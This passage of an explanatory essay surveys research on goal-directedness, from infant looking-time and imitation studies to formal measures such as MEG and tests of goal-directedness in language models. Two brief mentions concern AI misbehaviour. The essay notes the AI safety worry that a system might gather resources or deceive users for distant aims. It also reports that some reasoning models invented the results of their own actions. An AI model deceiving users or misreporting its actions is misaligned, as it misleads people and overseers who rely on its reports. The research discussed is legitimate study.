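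Gergely and colleagues concluded that one-year-olds can judge whether an action is rational. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes similar results at nine months and interprets them more cautiously. We can explain why the chicken crossed the road by saying "To get to the other side" or "It wanted to be on the other side," but only the second answer mentions a state of mind. The paper proposes that infants begin with explanations of the first kind and later extend them to beliefs and desires. If so, they start with something like the broad sense of "goal-directed" and acquire the narrow one later.

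Liu and Spelke found that six-month-olds expected an agent to take the most efficient path available, even if it had acted inefficiently before. This makes it less likely that the infants only expected the agent to move as it had in the past. They may still expect everything, not just agents, to take the shortest path.

Although efficiency suggests a goal, observers can also see one in inefficient movements. Schachner and Carey (2013) point out that people everywhere watch dances and rituals, whose movements are not an efficient way of getting anything. They argue that when a movement is clearly intentional but achieves nothing else efficiently, adults take the movement itself to be the goal. An observer could understand the woman who steps on every third tile in this way, since her steps follow her rule well but are a poor way to cross the corridor.

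### The same toy in a new place

When someone reaches for a toy on the left, the goal might be the toy or the place. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward tested which of these infants see as the goal. Infants watched a hand repeatedly reach for one of two toys. The experimenter then swapped the toys behind a screen, and the hand reached either along a new path for the same toy or along the old path for the other toy. As Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) report, infants' interest revived when the hand reached for the other toy, but not when it reached for the same toy in its new place.

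Woodward found this pattern at nine months and a weaker version at five months. Nine-month-olds did not show it when an object about the size and shape of an arm touched the toy. In other experiments described by Molina and Spelke (2004), six-month-olds connected the movements of two lifeless objects as cause and effect only if the objects touched. They connected the movements of two agents even at a distance, as adults do when they see one triangle chase another.

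Researchers disagree about whether infants need to see a person to attribute a goal. In one earlier study, six-and-a-half-month-olds attributed goals to people and to a humanoid robot but apparently not to a box. Csibra (2008), in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, showed infants of that age a box whose approach varied slightly but was always efficient, and these infants treated the box as having a goal. Csibra concluded that variable behaviour is the most important behavioural cue to a goal-directed agent.

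The experiment does not fully support that ranking, because it did not compare variation with every other cue. In *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, even five-month-olds attributed a goal to a box that seemed to move by itself. Kiraly (2003) discusses the possibility that infants also look for a noticeable effect at the end of an action. Still, the result with the varying box counts against the idea that infants must recognise a person, or something like one, before they attribute a goal.

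Still younger infants seem to need more evidence about what the goal is. At three months they look equally long at a reach for a new toy and a reach to a new place. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that infants of this age can learn either kind of goal. They expect a person to go for an object if she has kept reaching for it as it changed places, and to go for a place if she has kept reaching there whatever object was in it. They did not learn this from passive movements. A single reach could not give them evidence about which goal the person had, but seeing her act with the toys in several arrangements did.

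### How far to trust infants' looking

These studies infer what infants think from how long they look, but infants also look longer at things that merely look different. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, a preregistered meta-analysis of 76 published and unpublished studies. They concluded that perceptual and conceptual novelty influence looking independently, so an infant can look longer at an event because it is unexpected, and not only because it looks new.

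Many laboratories have repeated Woodward's result, but an attempt to replicate a stronger claim about infants failed. In 2012 Cannon and Woodward reported that 11-month-olds looked ahead to where a hand was going, and expected it to grasp the same object after the objects had swapped places. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (Ganglmayer et al., 2019), a joint replication by several laboratories, reported that infants anticipated the hand's old path and not its old goal. FORRT's database of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Infants generate goal‐based action predictions*.

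This does not overturn the 1998 result, because noticing that a reach was odd is easier than predicting it in time. But infants who notice a change of goal may not have been following the goal all along. *What do infants understand of others' action?* (2014) is more sceptical and argues that what psychologists call "action understanding" is a mixture of different processes of association and prediction.

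Researchers also disagree about where the ability to see goals comes from. Three-month-olds can't pick things up, but experimenters can give them "sticky mittens" that toys stick to. In a 2005 experiment, infants who had practised with the mittens looked longer when an actor reached for a new target, and those without practice did not. But Liu and Almeida (2022) write in *Knowing before doing* that in some experiments, infants who cannot yet reach show similar expectations without any training. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) warn that infants who wear the mittens may learn from seeing more of what happens when a hand touches a toy, rather than from practice in moving.

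### Trying and failing

In all these experiments, except for some scenes in the film, the agent reaches its goal. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether children can recognise a goal they never see anyone reach.

He tested 40 children aged 18 months, ten in each of four groups, with five specially made objects. These included a toy dumbbell that came apart if someone pulled hard and a cylinder with a string of beads that fitted inside it. One group saw an adult pull the dumbbell apart and put the beads in the cylinder. A second group saw the adult try three times and fail, with one hand slipping off the dumbbell or the beads falling outside the cylinder. The adult did not look or sound disappointed. A third group saw the adult handle the objects without trying to do either thing, and a fourth saw no demonstration.

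| What the children saw | Average number of target acts, out of five |
|---|---|
| Three failed attempts | 4.0 |
| Three completed acts | 3.8 |
| The adult handling the objects | 1.0 |
| No demonstration | 1.2 |

Children who had seen only failures produced the intended result about as often as those who had seen it achieved, and eight out of ten did so with the first object. Children who saw the adult handle the objects aimlessly often copied what he did, so those who had seen only failures were not simply avoiding imitation.

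When the adult tried to press a button with a stick, he missed to the left, then to the right, and then too high. A child could work out the target from the positions of the three misses. Scheffler's cat gives an observer much less evidence of its goal, since it only crouches. Repeated failures can help an observer identify a goal, but they do not explain what makes it true that the agent had that goal.

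Meltzoff then showed the dumbbell to 60 more children. Half saw a person's hands slip off it, and half saw mechanical pincers make much the same movements. Afterwards, 18 of the 30 who had watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, but only 3 of the 30 who had watched the machine did. He concluded that children of this age understand people, but not lifeless objects, in terms of goals and intentions.

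The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first. The experiment did not include a machine that succeeded, so the low figure might reflect a general reluctance to copy machines rather than a failure to see their goals. It would also be surprising if six-month-old babies could attribute a goal to a box and toddlers could not. Perhaps the toddlers saw no goal in these particular pincers, or saw one and did not adopt it.

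### What the cues have in common with the criteria

The cues resemble criteria that philosophers have proposed for having a goal. The last column of this table lists things that show much the same cue, but most people would say these things have no goal.

| Cue | Nearest criterion | A misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient means: the circle jumps only if something is in the way | Means-end structure | An elastic band stretched round a post goes straight when someone removes the post |
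| Constant target: the hand follows the toy to a new place | Plasticity | A magnet on a string swings toward a steel ball wherever the ball is |
| Varied route: the box approaches in different ways | Plasticity | A marble reaches the bottom of a bowl from any side |
| Failed attempt: the hand slips and pulls again | Persistence and the possibility of failure | Iron filings keep pressing against the card that covers a magnet |

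Infants respond to something close to plasticity and persistence, as Nagel defined them, before they can talk. This suggests that these properties describe how people recognise goals. That would explain why a marble can have both without having a goal, since the properties could usually be good evidence of a goal but sometimes mislead.

### What adults require for intentional action

Adults want more than this before they say that someone did a thing intentionally. Malle and Knobe (1997), in *The Folk Concept of Intentionality*, first found that people largely agree about which actions are intentional. When they asked people to define the word, the answers mentioned four things, and a further study supported a fifth, skill. In their model, someone does something intentionally if she has:

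- a desire for an outcome
- a belief that the action will lead to it
- an intention to perform the action
- awareness of what she is doing as she does it
- the skill to do it.

When psychologists test whether a rat presses a lever to get food, they look for something like desire and belief. The other three conditions require more than having a goal. The man who shifts in his chair while absorbed in a book is easing his back, but he lacks awareness, so on this model he does not shift intentionally. A beginner who throws a dart at the bull's-eye and hits it by luck had the goal and the intention but lacks the skill. We would say that she meant to hit it, but we would hesitate to say that she hit it intentionally.

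Failure can therefore be evidence that someone intends to do something, even though they haven't done it intentionally. The adult in Meltzoff's study appeared to intend to pull the dumbbell apart, and his failures were good evidence of this. But he didn't pull it apart intentionally, because he didn't pull it apart at all. Having a goal doesn't require skill either, since a clumsy cat can still hunt mice.

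The third condition conflicts with Bratman's view that the video-game player hits a target intentionally without intending to hit it. If the model is right about ordinary usage, most people hold something like the Simple View that Bratman rejected. He could reply that people rarely think about games in which hitting both targets is impossible, and that a concept that works for ordinary cases may need refining for such games.

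### Are goals only in the eye of the observer?

The film and the experiments give reason for doubt about attributing goals in general. Viewers of the film attributed love and rage to pieces of cardboard. Even Meltzoff's toddlers were mistaken in a way, because, as Meltzoff notes, the adult really intended only to give the impression of trying. If people see purpose this easily, biologists and philosophers may do so too.

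Okasha develops this doubt into a view called projectivism. Theorists have described many things as goal-directed, including an embryo's growth, the repair of tissue, a bird's migration, the writing of an article and the running of an engine. Each reliably reaches some endpoint despite disturbances, but they work in very different ways, and knowing how a salmon finds its stream doesn't help us understand how a tadpole becomes a frog. So they may not form a natural kind, a class whose members share an underlying nature, as samples of gold do. Perhaps they belong together only because they all remind us of someone consciously pursuing an aim, or of something designed by a person who had one.

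Okasha does not extend this to every goal. If mental representations cause much of what people do, he sees every reason to accept that the same is true of some animals, since we share ancestors and have similar nervous systems. The ethologist David McFarland went further and held that even human goals are a delusion that natural selection has given us. Okasha thinks the broad class could still be a natural kind if its members turned out to all represent their goals internally.

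The natural reply to projectivism is that a bias can respond to something real. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is too sensitive, but it is still detecting particles in the air. The infants likewise responded to real differences, distinguishing a jump over an obstacle from the same jump over nothing, and a reach from a passive movement. Students who watched Heider and Simmel's film forwards saw the large triangle hit the small one, while those who watched it backwards saw the small one hit the large one. Anyone could also use a camera and a ruler to check whether a shape's path changes when an obstacle is removed, without relying on observers' impressions.

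This reply shows that there is a pattern, but not that everything with the pattern is of one kind. "Jade" is the name of two different minerals that look much alike. The likeness is real, but studying the chemistry of one mineral is a poor way to learn about the other. Things that are goal-directed in the broad sense may also share a real likeness without being of one kind. If so, Okasha is right that they need not share a mechanism, but it does not follow that our reaction to them is all they have in common.

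A projectivist also has to explain why we take back some attributions and keep others. A viewer who learns how the film was made stops believing that the large triangle wanted to catch the circle, even if it still looks that way. A biologist who learns how a falcon tracks a pigeon does not usually decide that the falcon was never after the pigeon. The viewer has learned that the chase came from the person who moved the cardboard, whereas the biologist has found its source in the falcon itself.

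## Can goal-directedness be measured?

Computer scientists have tried to replace the observer's impression of a goal with a formula that applies equally to a falcon, a thermostat and a computer program. Many of them work on AI safety and want to know whether a program is pursuing a goal, and how strongly. Their formulas use different definitions of a goal, which is partly why they give different results for the thermostat.

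### What a definition has to do

The literature on AI safety suggests five tests for a definition of goal-directedness:

- It must restrict what can count as a goal. Researchers often represent a goal by a utility function, which assigns a utility to each outcome. But whatever a thing does, some utility function gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to anything else. If any utility function could be a goal, every stone would be pursuing one perfectly.
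- Mentioning the goal must help to explain and predict the behaviour, and it should help more when the system is more goal-directed.
- More goal-directed systems should generalise better, which means adapting to changed circumstances.
- They should take account of consequences further in the future.
- They should pursue their goals more efficiently, but they need only a minimal ability to achieve them. A weak chess player is trying to win just as a champion is.

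Explanatory value is the idea behind Dennett's intentional stance, and generalisation resembles plasticity and persistence. The demand for far-sightedness comes mainly from AI safety, where people worry that a system might gather resources or deceive its users now to achieve something much later. But a falcon that never thinks beyond the next pigeon still has a goal. Efficiency is also a doubtful criterion. A program designed to avoid extreme methods by picking at random from the best tenth of its options would be less efficient, but not obviously less goal-directed.

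### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned explanatory value into a calculation. They describe each system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that links inputs to outputs. As an agent, it does what best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. An observer starts by giving the two descriptions equal odds and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

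P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

For example, if the agent description gave the observed behaviour a probability of 0.03 and the device description gave it 0.01, the system would have a 75 per cent chance of being an agent.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which are the only possible goals. A device chooses each move based on its last move and the kind of square in front of the triangle. With 4 possible moves and 6 kinds of square, there are 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) rules that assign one move to each situation.

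The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to a path. A lower figure means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
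| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The agent description made the straight path over 900 times as probable as the device description did. It also fit the roundabout path better, so the method can recognise an inefficient agent. The method classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although people might say that it wanted to avoid walls. It also classified the random path as a device, with a probability of 92 per cent, but only because the method allows only two descriptions and neither fits.

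Orseau and colleagues also tested a path that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. When they considered only agents that keep one goal throughout, the device description scored better than the agent description, at 64.5 to 92.1 (lower is better). When they included agents that occasionally change their goal, the agent description's score fell to 30.3, making it the better of the two. This helps with Okasha's point that people often drop one aim for another, but it also shows that the result can depend on which agents the observer considers.

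They treat the thermostat as a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. In the general version of their theory, each extra bit in a description halves its initial weight. If the goal description needed three more bits than the rule to predict equally well, the thermostat would have a 1 in 9 chance of being an agent. A thermostat with limits of 19 and 21 °C probably counts as a device, because the goal of 20 °C predicts its switching less accurately than the rule does.

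The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that proposes moves and is as purely reactive as a thermostat. Describing how this network works would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description. On this approach, a system can therefore be an agent without looking ahead.

### A score for a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score in place of a choice between two descriptions. They take a goal to be a utility function over variables that the observer selects. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it serves the goal than by guessing at random:

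MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- U is the utility function, and π is the system's actual policy.
- D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options.
- π′ is a predicted policy. For each level of success at the goal, it is the most random policy that reaches that level, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to. The formula uses the level that gives the best prediction.
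- E_π means the average over what the system actually does, and Σ_D adds up the decisions.

The predictions cover every level of success, so the measure does not assume that a system with a goal is good at reaching it.

Suppose a mouse can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes toward the cheese in a proportion *p* of trials. The best prediction is that it does so with probability *p*, so its score is *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2.

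| How often it goes toward the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 |
| 80 per cent of the time | −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 |
| Half the time | −0.69 + 0.69 = 0 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident. They note that one could give a negative score to a system that does worse than chance.

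The score falls quickly as errors increase, and the observer's choice of variables affects what counts as an error. Suppose the mouse always sets off toward the cheese but slips on ice a fifth of the time and ends up on the wrong side. It scores 0.69 if we record which way it sets off, and 0.19 if we record only where it ends up.

Scores also add up over decisions, so ten perfect choices give a total of 6.9. The larger total means only that we have more evidence, not that the mouse is ten times as keen on cheese.

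If there is cheese on both sides, the mouse scores 0, because nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese. A system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot influence. It can therefore score above 0 only if some option would serve the goal less well, even if it has no chance of taking that option.

An on-off thermostat can score as high as the perfect mouse. If the goal is to return the temperature to a set range whenever it drifts out, the thermostat always picks the correct one of its two options and scores ln 2 per decision. A top score is therefore not evidence of anything like a belief or a desire.

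The same thermostat scores 0 if we change the goal slightly. Suppose the goal is to move closer to 20 °C at every moment, and the room warms and cools at the same steady rate. As the room warms from 19 to 21 °C, it first gets closer to 20 °C and then further away. The same happens as it cools back to 19 °C. If we score each moment separately, half the thermostat's decisions serve the goal, the same share as if it chose at random.

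In ordinary use, with no ice pack on the sensor, the score cannot show whether the thermostat's goal is to control the temperature of the room or of the sensor. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the observed conditions, and suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

The measure also relies on the observer to rule out trivial goals. A system that always responds the same way to a given situation gets a top score for the "goal" of producing those responses. The observer can avoid this by choosing variables such as where the mouse is or whether it has the cheese, which exclude the system's own actions.

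The measure can yield a narrower goal than the real one. In one experiment, a simulated agent on a grid of 4 by 10 squares had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When the region grew from one square to three, a perfect agent's score for reaching the region fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more ways of moving now led to success. But when the program searched for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the region, so the goal of reaching just those squares fitted its behaviour very well.

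Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through an intermediate stage, the system scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards the stage as towards the outcome. For example, a woman who presses a switch can light the room only by closing a circuit, so she scores at least as high for closing the circuit as for lighting the room, even if she has never thought about circuits. The result is useful in practice, however, because an observer who suspects that a system is planning for next week can look for the plan's effects on tomorrow.

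### A heater that cools

A system can do exactly what some goal requires by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. On this view, a goal is the outcome that such changes would serve.

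In one of their examples, a mouse on ice starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. The mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it sets off to the right, and 0.3 if it sets off to the left. If the ice became slippery enough that the mouse went where it intended only a quarter of the time, the two chances would swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice would set off to the left.

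To apply the test to a thermostat, Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that cools the room instead of warming it. When the room falls below 19 °C, the contact closes, the room gets colder and the contact stays closed. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test.

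Kenton and colleagues consider this an important insight because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. They say the same about programs that learn from rewards. Training would produce a different program if actions had different effects, but most of these programs stop adapting when it ends.

It is less clear that we should count the designers when we ask about the thermostat's own goal. The designers would pass the test without the thermostat, and nobody doubted that they had goals. The faulty torpedo's designers would have built it differently if they had foreseen the fault. The torpedo and its designers together therefore have the goal of hitting enemy ships, even though the torpedo is steering toward the ship that launched it.

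The thermostat cannot adapt without its designers, but this does not show that it has no goal in the broad sense. An insect that flies toward a light might be just as unable to adapt if its wing movements began to turn it the other way. People can find such changes hard too. If someone alters a bicycle so that turning the handlebars left steers it right, a rider who knows this may still fall off for days, even though she is trying to reach a gate. Kenton and colleagues allow for slow learners by letting a system adapt over repeated trials before assessing its policy.

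A fairly simple machine could then pass as an agent on its own, without its designer. An engineer might build a thermostat that tries each position of its contact for ten minutes and then uses whichever brought the room closer to 20 °C. If it were connected to the heater that cools, it would learn to close the contact in a warm room and open it in a cold one.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar requirement by classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rules. They hold that Class III processing is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

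Ordinary thermostats fall short of Class III, but Kagan and colleagues classify them inconsistently. They list on-off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, another name for the same thing, in Class II. By their definitions, a thermostat with limits at 19 and 21 °C should be in Class II, because between those limits its output depends on which one the room crossed last. The engineer's thermostat seems to reach Class III, because the results of its trials change its rule.

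One weakness of the causal test, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, is that it relies on a distinction between ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, and "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. For the same mouse, the test detects an agent if some variables are labelled as mechanisms and detects none if they aren't. It also gives only a yes or a no. But unlike a score based on ordinary behaviour, it takes account of what a system would do if its actions had different effects.

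### Beliefs for any regulator

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Their proof covered only regulators without unnecessary complexity. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a version that covers every good regulator, but the model is supplied by the observer. Whenever a system regulates successfully, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them in response to what it senses.

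They represent a goal by a "good set" of all the states that the observer counts as satisfactory. A system is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its surroundings stay in the good set for ever.

A simplified thermostat shows how the beliefs arise. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools at the same rate with it off. The thermostat turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. Minute by minute, the room goes from 19 °C to 20, 21, 20 and back to 19, then repeats the cycle. The room is therefore at 19 or 20 °C while the heating is on, and at 20 or 21 °C while it is off.

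An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs change as they should. Someone who believed that the room was at 19 or 20 °C should expect it to be at 20 or 21 °C after a minute of heating. If the sensor reads 21 °C, the thermostat switches to "off", which the observer treats as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 °C. That belief is less precise than the reading, but the theorem allows a system to lose detail.

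The theorem applies so widely that having beliefs in this sense may mean very little. A doorstop regulates a door by staying where it is, so under the theorem it has a belief about its surroundings. That belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial and contrast them with a detective's knowledge, which changes with each clue. A bowl that keeps a marble near the bottom would also have a trivial belief.

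An observer also can't use the theorem to find out what a system's goal is, because the observer has to choose the good set first. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 21 °C also keeps it between 0 and 40 °C, so it is a good regulator for either goal.

The theorem does suggest one way to handle failure, since the observer may attribute to a system beliefs that don't match its actual surroundings. A thermostat with a broken boiler no longer regulates its room, but we can interpret it as regulating an imaginary room with a working boiler. But we could also imagine a room with a cooling unit, where the same switching would serve the opposite goal, so we need some other reason to prefer one imaginary room.

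### Tests on language models

Language models can state a goal in words, but this does not show how far they pursue it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities for a given goal. Their score compares a model's performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

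goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the three, four or five blocks available. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. For a block 8 cm tall, a single measurement has a standard error of 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces this to 0.2 cm. A separate task tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was all it had to do. Suppose random choices would give towers averaging 15 cm, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17 cm, and its actual towers averaged 16.5 cm. Its score would be 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

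The experimenters tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their abilities fully. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task, and encouraging them in the prompt helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The experimenters left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the results of their own actions. The findings are therefore weak evidence about later models.

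A model may get a low score even when it is trying. Someone who can juggle and can recite a poem may be unable to do both at once, however hard she tries. Combining abilities may itself be an ability, which testing each one separately would not measure. However, Everitt and colleagues report that their scores agreed with other signs of persistence, such as whether a model started again after its tower fell down.

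In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model moved one step at a time toward a goal square on a fully visible grid. Its moves became less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

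In some grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. When the experimenters removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasteful moves were toward the key. In another grid, one of two equally short routes went past a useless key, and the model collected it in about two-thirds of runs. This suggests that the key attracted the model, though taking that route was not a mistake. The model's behaviour is similar to that of a rat that keeps pressing a lever when food comes just as often without pressing.

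Arghal and colleagues argue that we cannot determine a model's goals from its behaviour alone. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or behave well because doing so serves some other goal. They therefore also examined the model's internal activity, and extracted from it a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that is an error on the real grid might then be sensible on the map, much as a man who goes to the wrong postbox may be acting reasonably on a false belief.

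This is close to Okasha's suggestion that we look for an inner representation of the goal. But finding where a model represents the goal square is not quite enough, because the model may represent the key and the walls just as clearly. These representations show what information the model has, but we need its behaviour to tell which of the represented locations it is trying to reach.

### In the eye of the beholder

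Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it represents.

Several of their examples concern MEG. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so we cannot distinguish a mouse looking for some from one wandering about. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, we cannot tell whether it wants to reach the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues would give such cases a score of 0. But this score would mean that the observations contain no evidence, not that the mouse has no goal.

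Another problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or take it away for later. We could add details indefinitely, and each one gives a slightly different goal that may fit the behaviour equally well.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If the first mouse moves away from it, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first expects the second to do. Measures designed for a single agent leave this out, and calculations that include it quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

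Examining a system's internals still requires the observer to make choices. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained a program to detect goal-directedness from the internal activity of other programs. Xu and Rivera first had to decide which training methods would produce goal-directed examples.

A measure can depend on the observer's choices and still detect real differences. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we have chosen, everyone who measures correctly gets the same answer. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities are subjective, but given the same starting assumptions, their method distinguishes a triangle that moves in circles from one that goes straight to a balloon. Virgo and colleagues likewise hold that the observer chooses the interpretation, but that the patterns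 that make it possible are real properties of the system.

This reply answers the objection that the measures show nothing about the system, but it does not establish a single correct score. We can convert a speed relative to a train into a speed relative to the ground if we know the train's speed, but no similar rule converts the thermostat's score for staying between its limits into its score for moving closer to 20 °C.

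Some of these choices can be tested by experiment, however. To learn whether a mouse wants one particular piece of cheese, an experimenter can replace it with another piece. If there is no cheese in the grid, she can add some and see whether the mouse changes course. These experiments rule out some goals but leave others, and a score can compare only the goals that someone has thought to include.
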